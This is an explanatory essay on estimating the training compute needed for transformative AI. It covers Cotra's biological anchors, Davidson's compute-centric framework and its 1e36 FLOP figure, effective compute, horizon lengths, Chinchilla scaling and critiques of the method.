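# What AI capabilities of 2023–2026 imply for the compute needed to reach transformative AI

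## What does a compute requirement for transformative AI mean?

Transformative AI is AI that affects the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. One way to forecast when it might first be built is to estimate how much computation it would take to train, and then when developers will be able to afford that much. The best-known estimates came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) worked mainly from comparisons with the human brain. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) kept that starting point and added a model of how AI would speed up its own development.

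Training compute is the computation used to train a model, which involves running it over a very large number of examples and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or a brain.) Training an ordinary language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 1e11 × 1e12 = 6e23 FLOP, where 6e23 means a 6 followed by 23 zeros. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Large models trained since 2023 took roughly 1e25 to 1e27 FLOP, two to four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more.

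Forecasters could have counted researchers, data or money, but compute is easier to count. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, an explainer of Cotra's method, says the point of the method is that, if compute is the key bottleneck, forecasters can estimate a concrete quantity instead of asking the vague question of when transformative AI will arrive.

There is fairly good evidence that compute is the key bottleneck at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It splits their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, into the parts due to training compute, algorithmic progress shared across the field, the developer's own techniques, and everything else. For the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute behind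 the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared algorithmic progress made each FLOP only 7.5 times as effective. Across all 809 models, though, compute explained just 32% of the variation, and efficiency differed 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles even after allowing for developer and release date, so compute is a poor guide to any particular model. Developers may also put their best data and engineering into their largest runs, in which case the regression would attribute some of the effect to compute.

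### Physical and effective compute

Physical compute is the number of operations the hardware actually performs. It leaves out the fact that a FLOP buys more each year, because researchers keep finding better architectures and training methods. Effective compute corrects for this:

E = C × A

Here C is physical training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, in which A equals 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. It reports that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, with 2019 as the base year, A was 700 in 2026.

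Suppose a developer trained a model in 2025 with 5e26 physical FLOP, and algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2022. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found about this rate, with the compute needed for a fixed performance halving roughly every eight months. Three years of progress give A = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so E = 5e26 × 27, or about 1.4e28 2022-FLOP (effective compute with 2022 as the base year). This means a developer using 2022 methods would have needed about 1.4e28 operations to get the same model. The result is quite sensitive to the assumed rate. At 10x a year, the fastest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the same training run comes to 5e29 2022-FLOP.

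A compute requirement depends on the year of the algorithms it assumes, and forecasters easily lose track of this base year. Davidson puts his median requirement for AI that can do all cognitive tasks at about 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but *Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page of the online model that goes with his report, gives the same 1e36 with 2022 algorithms. If algorithms improve 3x a year, two years of progress are worth a factor of nine, so 1e36 2020-FLOP is only about 1.1e35 2022-FLOP. (Davidson assumes that the relevant algorithms double in efficiency only every 2.5 years, which makes the factor 1.7.) An error of this size hardly matters for an estimate that is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, but it matters a good deal for a claim that today's models are within a factor of ten of some threshold. Moving the base year forward shrinks the requirement and the effective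 compute of existing models by the same factor, so the comparison holds as long as both are converted.

In Davidson's precise definition, a requirement of, say, 1e36 operations means that experts in 2020 could have trained the system if they had been given that much compute and two to five years to experiment with it. The amount actually needed may be lower, because if algorithms become a thousand times more efficient, 1e33 operations will be enough. The framework therefore assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough with the ideas of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce that amount.

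### From a requirement to a date

Nobody knows the requirement to within even a factor of a thousand, so forecasters state it as a requirement distribution, which is a probability distribution over the training compute that would be enough to produce transformative AI with the algorithms of a stated year. Cotra's distribution combines several hypotheses based on biology. Her hypotheses about brain-sized neural networks alone have medians that range from about 1e31 to about 1e38 FLOP, depending on how much experience a model must process before it learns whether it did well.

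To get dates from a distribution over compute requirements, a forecaster also has to assume how fast effective compute will grow. Davidson's introductory post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes the core of Cotra's method as three factors: the requirement distribution, the rate at which new ideas lower it, and the rate at which training runs get bigger. The probability that transformative AI is trainable by a given year is then the share of the distribution that lies below that year's largest training run, measured in effective compute.

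Suppose the largest training run in 2025 uses 1.4e28 2022-FLOP, physical compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 12x a year, slightly more than one order of magnitude. Developers would reach a requirement of 1e31, which is 2.9 orders of magnitude away, in under three years, and a requirement of 1e36 in a little over seven. If effective compute grew by only half an order of magnitude a year, they would take about six and sixteen years.

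Davidson made a comparison of this kind by running three requirements through Cotra's growth assumptions and through his own, which include more spending and AI that speeds up research:

| Requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Year under Cotra's growth assumptions | Year under Davidson's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| about 1e33 | 2043 | 2038 |
| about 1e36 | 2050 | 2044 |
| about 1e39 | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the requirement a millionfold adds nineteen years in one column and twelve in the other. The two models differ by more than the table shows, because Cotra's years are for transformative AI and Davidson's are for the automation of all cognitive tasks, which is harder.

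A forecaster can come to expect transformative AI much sooner without lowering their estimate of the compute it requires. The forecasting group AI Futures Project reports in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that Davidson's model originally predicted 2040 with his own settings, but predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for the faster growth in compute and algorithms since then.

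The distribution can also assign some probability to no amount of compute being enough with the base year's methods. The probability of success then levels off below 100%, however fast training runs grow. In Davidson's simulations, on the *Monte Carlo analysis* page, it reaches 89% by 2100, though part of the remaining 11% comes from requirements that are finite but too large to be met by then.

### What the forecasts aim at

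Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect and leaves open which abilities it would have. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she describes it as a program, or set of programs, with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she gives a more exact test, a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The industrial revolution raised growth by roughly that factor, from about 0.1% to about 1% a year.

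Other forecasters use the automation of research as their target. The milestones in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* include an Automated Coder, which could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project, and a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make all of the project's human researchers obsolete. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, from Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, uses a wider target, AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

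Davidson's target is AI that could "readily" perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably put the AI to work on the task after no more than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could in principle do remotely, as well as the thinking involved in physical jobs, such as a plumber making sense of what is under the sink. Actually automating those tasks also requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as there are people to replace.

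Automating all economic tasks is harder still because some of them are physical, so it depends on robots, factories and machines as well as training compute. In Davidson's model, unlimited AI that handled every cognitive task, with no additional physical capital, would raise world output only about sixfold. The label "full economic automation" on his results page is misleading because it refers to cognitive tasks in the general economy.

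Changing the definition of transformative AI changes the compute requirement, even without new evidence. Davidson started from Cotra's distribution for transformative AI and raised it by one order of magnitude purely because his target was harder to reach. In his best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, at 1e32 FLOP and all of them at 1e36. Someone who accepted the whole model could therefore give requirements for advanced AI that differ by up to a factor of 10,000. The dates are closer together because AI is by then accelerating its own progress. The median year is 2038 for 20% of cognitive tasks and 2043 for all of them, with the automation of AI research and development only a few months before the latter. Forecasts published since 2023 are often about the automation of coding or AI research, and a lower requirement for either is compatible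 with 1e36 FLOP for all cognitive tasks.

### Effective at what?

The unit's main weakness is that A depends on how performance is measured. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that any definition of effective compute has to choose a measure of performance first. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain from shared algorithmic progress on MMLU-Pro, but an 11-fold gain when they repeated the analysis with a set of hard mathematics problems. A run of 1e25 physical FLOP at the end of their period was thus equivalent to 7.5e25 FLOP with the starting period's methods on MMLU-Pro, and to 1.1e26 FLOP on the mathematics problems.

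The choice of reference algorithm matters even more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers, the architecture of current language models, with LSTMs, the older networks they displaced, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Across a series of ever larger Transformers of one modern type, efficiency therefore grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against a standard Transformer. The paper extrapolates a long way from experiments on small models, but its result still casts doubt on the conversion to 2022-FLOP above, because the rate of 3x a year comes from a period that includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which developers had already made by 2022.

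A is harder to estimate for transformative AI. Researchers can measure how much less compute it now takes to reach GPT-2's level because they can compare it with the compute used to train GPT-2. No one has trained a transformative system, so forecasters have no such baseline and must estimate A from tasks that models can already do. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, lists this problem among the limits of the concept, because algorithms may reduce the compute needed for old capabilities faster than they extend the frontier. Estimates from existing tasks could then overstate progress toward transformative AI, but they could also understate it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which measured a 25-fold gain in one domain, argued that new capabilities might represent gains of 100-fold or more.

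Capability is also not really one quantity. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They acknowledge that no single number captures what a model can do. The scale works better than one might expect, but Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their place on the scale predicted, and worse on a benchmark that used images. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that better algorithms will improve the "narrow" skills useful for AI research much faster than the "broad" ones that the economy needs. In that case, automating AI research and automating all cognitive tasks would each need their own A.

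Training compute now determines less of a model's ability than it used to. Reasoning models learn by reinforcement to work through a problem at length before answering, so part of their ability comes from computation done after training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but with a much higher cost per answer.

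Forecasters still use effective compute because the alternative, physical FLOP, is worse. Physical FLOP counts from 2020 and 2025 are not directly comparable. *GATE* also defends effective compute by noting that major AI labs plan with it. It is sensible to treat the measure as accurate to about an order of magnitude over a few years, and as less reliable as the gap between the base year and the target year widens.

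Cotra and Davidson set their compute requirements when only much weaker models existed. Models trained on 1e25 to 1e27 physical FLOP have since learned to reason, write software and do part of AI research. An ability that arrives with less compute than expected makes the high requirements less plausible, while a huge training run that fails to produce transformative AI rules out some of the low ones. Should the old estimates be lowered, kept or raised, given the same target and base year?

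## What did the biological anchors say was needed?

No transformative model existed in 2020 for Cotra to measure, so she turned to biology, which had already produced human intelligence. A biological anchor is an amount of computation that occurs in nature, such as what one brain performs between birth and adulthood, adjusted for how much worse engineers are likely to do than nature. Cotra used six anchors, with central estimates from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP. Her requirement distribution is a weighted mixture of the six anchors.

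Three of the six anchors, which together carry 65% of the weight, use the same method. Cotra started from the brain's computing speed, then estimated what neural network would match it and how much compute training that network would take.

### From a brain to a training run

Joe Carlsmith, in a report on brain computation for Coefficient Giving, gave a median of about 1e15 FLOP per second for running one type of brain model. The brain's anatomy suggests a similar number, since it has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires between once every ten seconds and twice a second. Carlsmith warned that his figure is not uniquely "equivalent" to the brain. If it is roughly right, running a brain-sized model was already affordable in 2020, when a $10,000 chip could perform about 1e14 FLOP per second, but training one was expensive.

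Cotra added a factor of ten because the network architectures of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain's. She therefore estimated that a transformative model would run on about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is as much experience as a person has in one second, or about three tokens of text for a language model.

Cotra next estimated the number of parameters. In most networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations every time the network runs, and a model that kept pace with human speech or reactions would run 0.1 to 10 times a second. That gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so a model performing 1e16 operations per second would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra centered her distribution on 3e14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion.

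A bigger model needs more data. From scaling laws, the regularities that researchers had measured in existing models, Cotra estimated that the number of data points grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. A model ten times larger would need about six times more data. Her formula for the whole training run is:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, P is its number of parameters, and K is a constant. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience the model must process to learn whether it did well. The number of data points is K × P^0.8, and each lasts H subjective seconds.

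Cotra's worked example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed it would need a brain between a bee's and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. A person needs hours to get good at a new game, so she set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700, the model needs about 6.5e10 data points, for a total of 1e11 × 3,600 × 6.5e10, or about 2e25 FLOP. (The report misprints the parameter count as 1e11, but its total matches 3 billion.) This would have cost $200 million at 2020 prices, which she thought explained why nobody had done it.

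The same arithmetic for the brain-sized model gives 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8, or about 6.5e14 data points, roughly two per parameter. If each data point lasts a subjective year, training takes 1e16 × 3.2e7 × 6.5e14, or about 2e38 FLOP. Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions instead of central values, so her medians differ from these simple products. Her median is about 1e38 FLOP for a horizon of around a year, and 7 to 20 times lower than the simple product for the shorter horizons she considered.

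### How long is the horizon?

Training compute is proportional to H, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought H could plausibly be anywhere from one subjective second to several subjective years, a range of about eight orders of magnitude.

Predicting the next word has a short horizon because each prediction can be scored immediately. Cotra expected short-horizon models to do a good deal of useful work, including customer service, routine programming and the chores of a research assistant. She guessed that they could automate more than 5% of the work people do, measured by economic value, or make it much more efficient.

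Cotra argued for long horizons because she thought a model could speed up economic growth tenfold only if it learned new jobs or new fields of science about as efficiently as people do. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, is far less efficient. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, played for 400,000 subjective years. Cotra doubted that researchers would design a much better procedure by hand. She thought they would more likely have to use gradient descent to train a model that is itself an efficient learner, which is called meta-learning. Each data point in meta-learning is one complete attempt at mastering something. Evolution presumably selected animals for quick learning in much the same way, with one trial per generation, so a horizon of months or years seemed the natural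 default.

She also listed ways around this. People can reward behaviour they expect to help later, as parents do with homework, so training need not wait for the final result. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together, which became much more important once reasoning models arrived. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match takes about twenty, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

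Most training would probably mix horizons, and the average, or effective horizon, would depend heavily on the mix. Suppose a share q of the data goes to one-second skills, the same share of what remains goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. If q is 0.8, the effective horizon is 15 minutes, and if q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years. Nobody could measure q in 2020 because the model did not exist yet.

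Cotra divided the range of effective horizon lengths into three bands and made each a separate anchor. The short band runs from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a median of 32 seconds. The medium band runs from 1,000 seconds to about twelve days, with a median of 8.8 hours, and the long band extends to 32 years, with a median of about one year.

### The anchors that skip the network

The lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds (32 years), that is 1e24 FLOP, only about ten times what AlphaStar's training took. Cotra raised it by a factor of 1,000, to 1e27. She admitted that the size of the adjustment was somewhat arbitrary, but she had fairly concrete reasons for making it large. GPT-3 had already needed about 100 human lifetimes of experience, and AlphaStar 10,000. Babies may also be born with some knowledge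 of faces, language and physics that a model would have to acquire. And a brief comparison of human technologies with natural ones had found that human products tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture, which is the closer analogy to training, but only 10 to 1,000 times more to run. She then corrected for levels of compute that developers had already reached, which moved the median to 1e28.

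For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain's computing speed but assumed only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, reasoning that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. With horizons of 1 to 32 years, this gives a median of about 3e33 FLOP. She doubted that researchers could soon design a network that unfolds from so few parameters. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's, so by the same logic it should have cost only a few million dollars to train a model to learn new video games, and nobody had done so. She found the genome more useful as a hint about how much of the training data needs a long horizon.

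The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all animal brains since neurons first appeared. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 1e21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they would perform 1e25 FLOP per second, or 1e41 FLOP over about 1e16 seconds. She thought engineers could improve on natural selection but did not adjust the total for this, partly to compensate for things she might have left out.

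| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One brain's computation over 32 years | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
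| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized model, feedback within months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. In that case Cotra assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century.

Later accounts don't always match these figures. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, for example, lists five anchors and puts the evolution anchor at 1e45, ten thousand times Cotra's number.

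### Weights and the compute already spent

Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She treated the long-horizon network as a naive and rather conservative default, and thought it 80% likely that this much compute or less would be enough. Each of the anchors that need less compute depends on some departure from the default, such as a shortcut around long training episodes. She thought the medium horizon most likely because the shortcuts she could think of could plausibly shorten the horizon of meta-learning by a factor of 100 or 1,000, but probably not by a factor of a million.

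The three anchors with the lowest compute estimates have 35% of the total weight, and adding the medium-horizon network brings this to 65%, so the median of the mixture lies close to the medium-horizon estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten, removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast. The genome and evolution anchors mostly affect the tails of the distribution.

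Some anchors also gave a real chance to amounts of compute that developers had already used. She argued that if 1e23 FLOP had been enough, some company would have built a transformative model by then, or at least one with a massive economic effect. She set the probability of any requirement below 1e23, the size of AlphaStar's training run, to roughly zero. Between 1e23 and 1e27 she applied a discount that shrank steadily on a logarithmic scale, since AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million and companies would have spent far more if they had expected a large profit. She applied no discount above 1e27. These changes removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor, 10% in the short-horizon anchor, and less than 5% in each of the others.

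The discount is a rough version of a calculation that anyone using these anchors has to repeat as training runs grow. The result depends on how quickly a transformative model would have visible economic effects. Cotra's case for the discount was strong at 1e23 FLOP and, by her own account, absent above 1e27 FLOP, because no company had tried a training run near that size.

### What changed in 2022

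In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra brought her median date for transformative AI forward from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave a 15% chance of it arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given only 15% by 2036. Going from 15% to 35% triples the odds, so she was in effect treating what she had seen and thought about since 2020 as three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

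The change she ranked first was a narrower target. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, scientific research above all. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research and engineering. If the field needed ten more years of human work to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. The most important system would then be the automated AI researcher, which should be easier to build because it has to master only one field. A commenter objected that frontier research also needs compute for experiments, so automating the researchers might speed it up by much less than tenfold.

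The lower target weakened the case for long horizons. A model that does machine-learning research can stay fairly close to its training data, which is unusually rich. There is a huge amount of code, and it shows most of the reasoning behind it, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking behind the experiment. Cotra concluded that the first transformative models probably wouldn't need to learn new skills efficiently. She still expected AI to become an efficient learner eventually, but only after less efficient coding models had greatly accelerated machine-learning research.

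This was mostly a change of mind about what is necessary. Cotra wrote that she had seen little evidence in those two years that meta-learning on hard skills took less compute than she had thought. GPT-3 could translate a sentence when given two examples in its prompt, but a bilingual person would also grasp that task at once, so she did not take this as evidence about skills that take people hours or months to learn.

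She also added an anchor called GPT-N, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one subjective second, compared with an average of about 32 for the old short-horizon anchor. For the same model size, that lowers the requirement about 32-fold, from 1e31 to about 3e29 FLOP. Her anchor allowed developers to supplement training on prediction with reinforcement learning from human feedback, as long as this used far less data than the original training and so hardly affected the total.

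Another of Cotra's corrections changed the estimated price of compute but not the amount required. In 2020 she had assumed that a dollar buys 1e17 FLOP. She now thought the true figure for 2020 had been nearly ten times higher, the product of three separate corrections (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). A training run of 1e31 FLOP would therefore cost about $11 trillion rather than $100 trillion. She had assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, so a fixed budget would cover the same run about eight years sooner.

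Her other reasons also bear more on dates than on compute. She had begun to consider that profits from early AI would attract more research spending, and that AI would speed up research, which Davidson went on to model. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. But writing three months before ChatGPT came out, she was also surprised that companies hadn't made more commercial use of language models by mid-2022, and took this as some evidence that the models were less impressive than they looked.

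Readers noticed an odd pattern in Cotra's new probabilities, which imply an almost 4% chance of transformative AI arriving each year between 2036 and 2040, but only 1% a year in the 2040s. She replied that the numbers would probably shift if she thought about them more, but she wasn't sure the pattern was a bad sign. Her reason was that spending on training can't keep growing so fast once developers spend tens of billions of dollars on it, so the cumulative probability should rise more slowly after that. One reader answered that she would have to be fairly sure of a slowdown around 2040 to get those numbers, and that allowing for uncertainty about its timing would give a smoother curve.

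### Chinchilla in both directions

Between the report and the update, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a result known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained to test it. They found that developers make the best use of a given amount of compute when they increase data in proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra had estimated from earlier work that data should grow with the 0.8th power of the number of parameters.

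Putting this directly into her formula raises the compute requirement. Jacob Hilton calculated the increase in a comment on nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. If a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current ones, it needs 100,000^0.2 = 10 times more compute than the report estimated. For Cotra's central model, which is about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, the same calculation gives a factor of about 4.

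Cotra read the result this way too, because she first sets the model's size by comparison with the brain and then asks how much data it needs. Some commenters on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* objected that Hoffmann and colleagues had found a way to reach a given level of performance with less compute. Developers could still use the old method, so the commenters thought the discovery should not raise the amount of compute needed.

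Chinchilla raises the compute estimate if a transformative model must have about 3e14 parameters and the best ratio of data to parameters, but lowers it if the model only has to reach a certain level of performance, whatever its size. A biological argument also supports the second reading. Doubling an animal's data would mean roughly doubling the length of its childhood, which raises its risk of dying before it reproduces. Evolution may therefore have produced brains that are too large for the little data they get, in which case a smaller model with more data could match them.

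Hilton's tenfold increase in training compute would roughly disappear if human-level performance needed about a third of the parameters Cotra assumed, and nobody knows the right size precisely enough to rule that out. When data and FLOP per second are both proportional to parameters, training compute grows as the square of the model's size, so a model a third as large takes about a ninth of the compute.

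There are also objections to the reading that requires less compute. People learn language from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model sees, so the brain may follow a different scaling law. Data supply is another concern. One commenter put the report's median at 22 trillion data points. That is well below the product of the central values above, but about seven times the 3.2 trillion tokens of text that nostalgebraist estimated were publicly available at the time. Developers who run short of data can train a larger model on less of it, which takes more compute, or turn to audio, video and human feedback.

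Chinchilla therefore shifts the compute estimate by about one order of magnitude in either direction, much less than the six orders of magnitude between a horizon of seconds and one of a year.

### Are brains the wrong comparison?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in a long essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. Multiplying the estimate by ten or a thousand to allow for engineers' inefficiency does not help, he argued, because nobody has any basis for choosing the factor. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviewed the essay together with Cotra's report in February 2022.

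He also doubted that better ideas can be treated as a reduction in the compute needed. *Bio Anchors* reproduces one of his challenges: play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing power of DeepMind's AlphaGo but only the technology of 2006. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, a decade of progress is worth a factor of 16, so this should have been possible. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to publish ways of training networks with many layers. The example supports his doubt, although Cotra's definition allows researchers several years to experiment with the extra compute, during which they might have found some of the missing ideas. Yudkowsky expected transformative AI sooner than she did, partly because so many people were looking for a new approach that might make the old compute requirement irrelevant.

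Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had already answered sceptics of the method in general terms in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for limiting the range of reasonable answers, though he did not expect it to find the right one. For that purpose, the evolution anchor only has to be more computation than is needed, even if nobody would train a model that way. Cotra had some evidence that it is. By her figures, AlphaStar's training used less computation than the world's animals perform in one second, yet it produced something considerably more capable than a primitive jellyfish. Natural selection also worked with a noisy signal, and with populations whose sizes were not set to save computation.

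This defence works better for the ends of the distribution than for its middle. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 essay that sides with Yudkowsky, argues that a rough estimate built from several guesses works only when each guess is about right. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two produce a total error of less than a factor of five, but one guess with no connection to reality ruins the result. The essay takes the nematodes as a sign that Cotra's method was producing guesses with no such connection, in which case there would be no reason to trust the other anchors. That seems too strong, since the network anchors don't depend on the nematodes. But they do depend on the horizon, and Cotra's weights of 20%, 30% and 15% for it reflect her intuition about a quantity nobody had measured.

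The bounds are also more useful for policy than for estimating the compute requirement. An upper limit of 1e41 FLOP helps persuade people that transformative AI could plausibly come this century, but it gives little help in choosing between 1e30 and 1e36. New evidence can change only the lower limit, because it is based on what developers have already tried. They have since trained models close to the 1e27 FLOP at which Cotra's discount ended.

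## Why did the compute-centric framework put full automation at 1e36 FLOP?

Davidson got 1e36 by taking Cotra's median, about 1e35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and multiplying it by ten to allow for his harder target. This step appears in a footnote to his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which gives no calculation for the factor of ten. Most of his own work on requirements went into estimating how much less compute would be enough for AI that can do only some of the tasks. He needed those estimates because in his model such AI speeds up the research that leads to full automation.

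In his simulations Davidson applied the same step to Cotra's whole distribution, so the medians of her six anchors run from 1e29 FLOP (lifetime) to 1e42 (evolution). According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the report, he also cut the probability that training would take more compute than evolution used, from 10% to 4%. The simulated date for full automation of cognitive tasks has a 10th percentile of 2029, a median of 2043 and an 80th percentile of 2070. Davidson acknowledged that his median requirement was high compared with some people's, and he ran the simulations again with a median of about 1e31. Lowering the requirement by a factor of 100,000 moved the median date only about ten years earlier, to 2033.

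### What "readily" means

Every threshold in the framework refers to tasks that AI can "readily" perform, meaning that the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and that organisations could finish them within one year if they made them a priority. Automating a task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it, but this condition rarely matters in the simulations and usually changes the results by less than a year.

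Suppose an AI can write a good presentation, but only from a plan in a special format. If companies would have to reorganise for three years to produce such plans, the AI can't readily perform the task. A task does count, though, if someone could profitably hand it to AI within the year, even if nobody has done so yet. The definition therefore requires more than a high benchmark score but less than actual adoption.

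The percentages weight each task by the total people earned doing it in 2020. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labour, so 1% of tasks is worth roughly $500 billion a year and 20% is worth $10 trillion. Estimates of annual AI revenue at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, and Davidson concluded that AI could not yet readily perform even 1% of tasks. This evidence is fairly weak, because he did not know how reliable the estimates were, AI can add more to output than its sellers earn, and sales reflect what customers have already adopted rather than what they could adopt in a year. Still, the estimates would have to be too low by a factor of five or more to overturn his conclusion.

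### The gap between 20% and 100%

The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks and the amount needed for 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he found anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. The choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary, but he thought AI could reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as driving, and might already be transforming the economy at 50%.

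He borrowed a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape and AI is a rising flood. Higher ground represents tasks that are harder for AI, and the area of each region represents its economic value. The gap is how much further the water must rise to cover the peaks once it has covered a fifth of the land.

The best reason to expect a wide gap is that AI's strengths differ so much from people's. Some tasks resemble what a language model does in training, come with plenty of data, or have answers that are easy to check. Others require a reliability that AI lacks. To estimate the gap, Davidson used an extrapolation by Lukas Finnveden of how ever larger successors to GPT-3 would score on a set of language benchmarks. The last benchmark to pass 90% needed four to five orders of magnitude more compute than the first. Davidson reduced this to three, partly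 because the newer Chinchilla method of training gets more improvement from each increase in compute. He then added two because researchers choose benchmarks that suit the models available at the time, while paid work is much more varied, which brought his estimate from this evidence to about five orders of magnitude.

The gap could be wider still if some jobs need reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, has 139 million parameters and took about 2e23 FLOP to train. That is four orders of magnitude more than the roughly 1e19 FLOP used to train GPT-1, a language model with 117 million parameters. Cotra's horizons also suggest a gap of about five orders of magnitude if AI can learn a fifth of tasks from ten-second episodes but needs month-long ones for the rest. Davidson gave horizons little weight because he wasn't sure the concept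 was useful.

Comparisons with animal brains suggest a narrower gap. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours, and Davidson allowed another factor of three for improvements in how the human brain works, which gives humans roughly a tenfold advantage. If training compute grows as the square of model size, the factor in compute is 100. If it grows only in proportion to the computation a brain performs while growing up, the factor is about ten. So if chimpanzees couldn't do 20% of cognitive tasks even after evolution had selected them for it, the gap might be only one or two orders of magnitude. Rats have brains about 100 times smaller than ours, and Davidson thought it "not crazy" that suitably selected rats could do 20% of tasks, which would imply a gap of four to six orders of magnitude. He found the chimpanzee comparison more plausible, though nobody has a way to test either.

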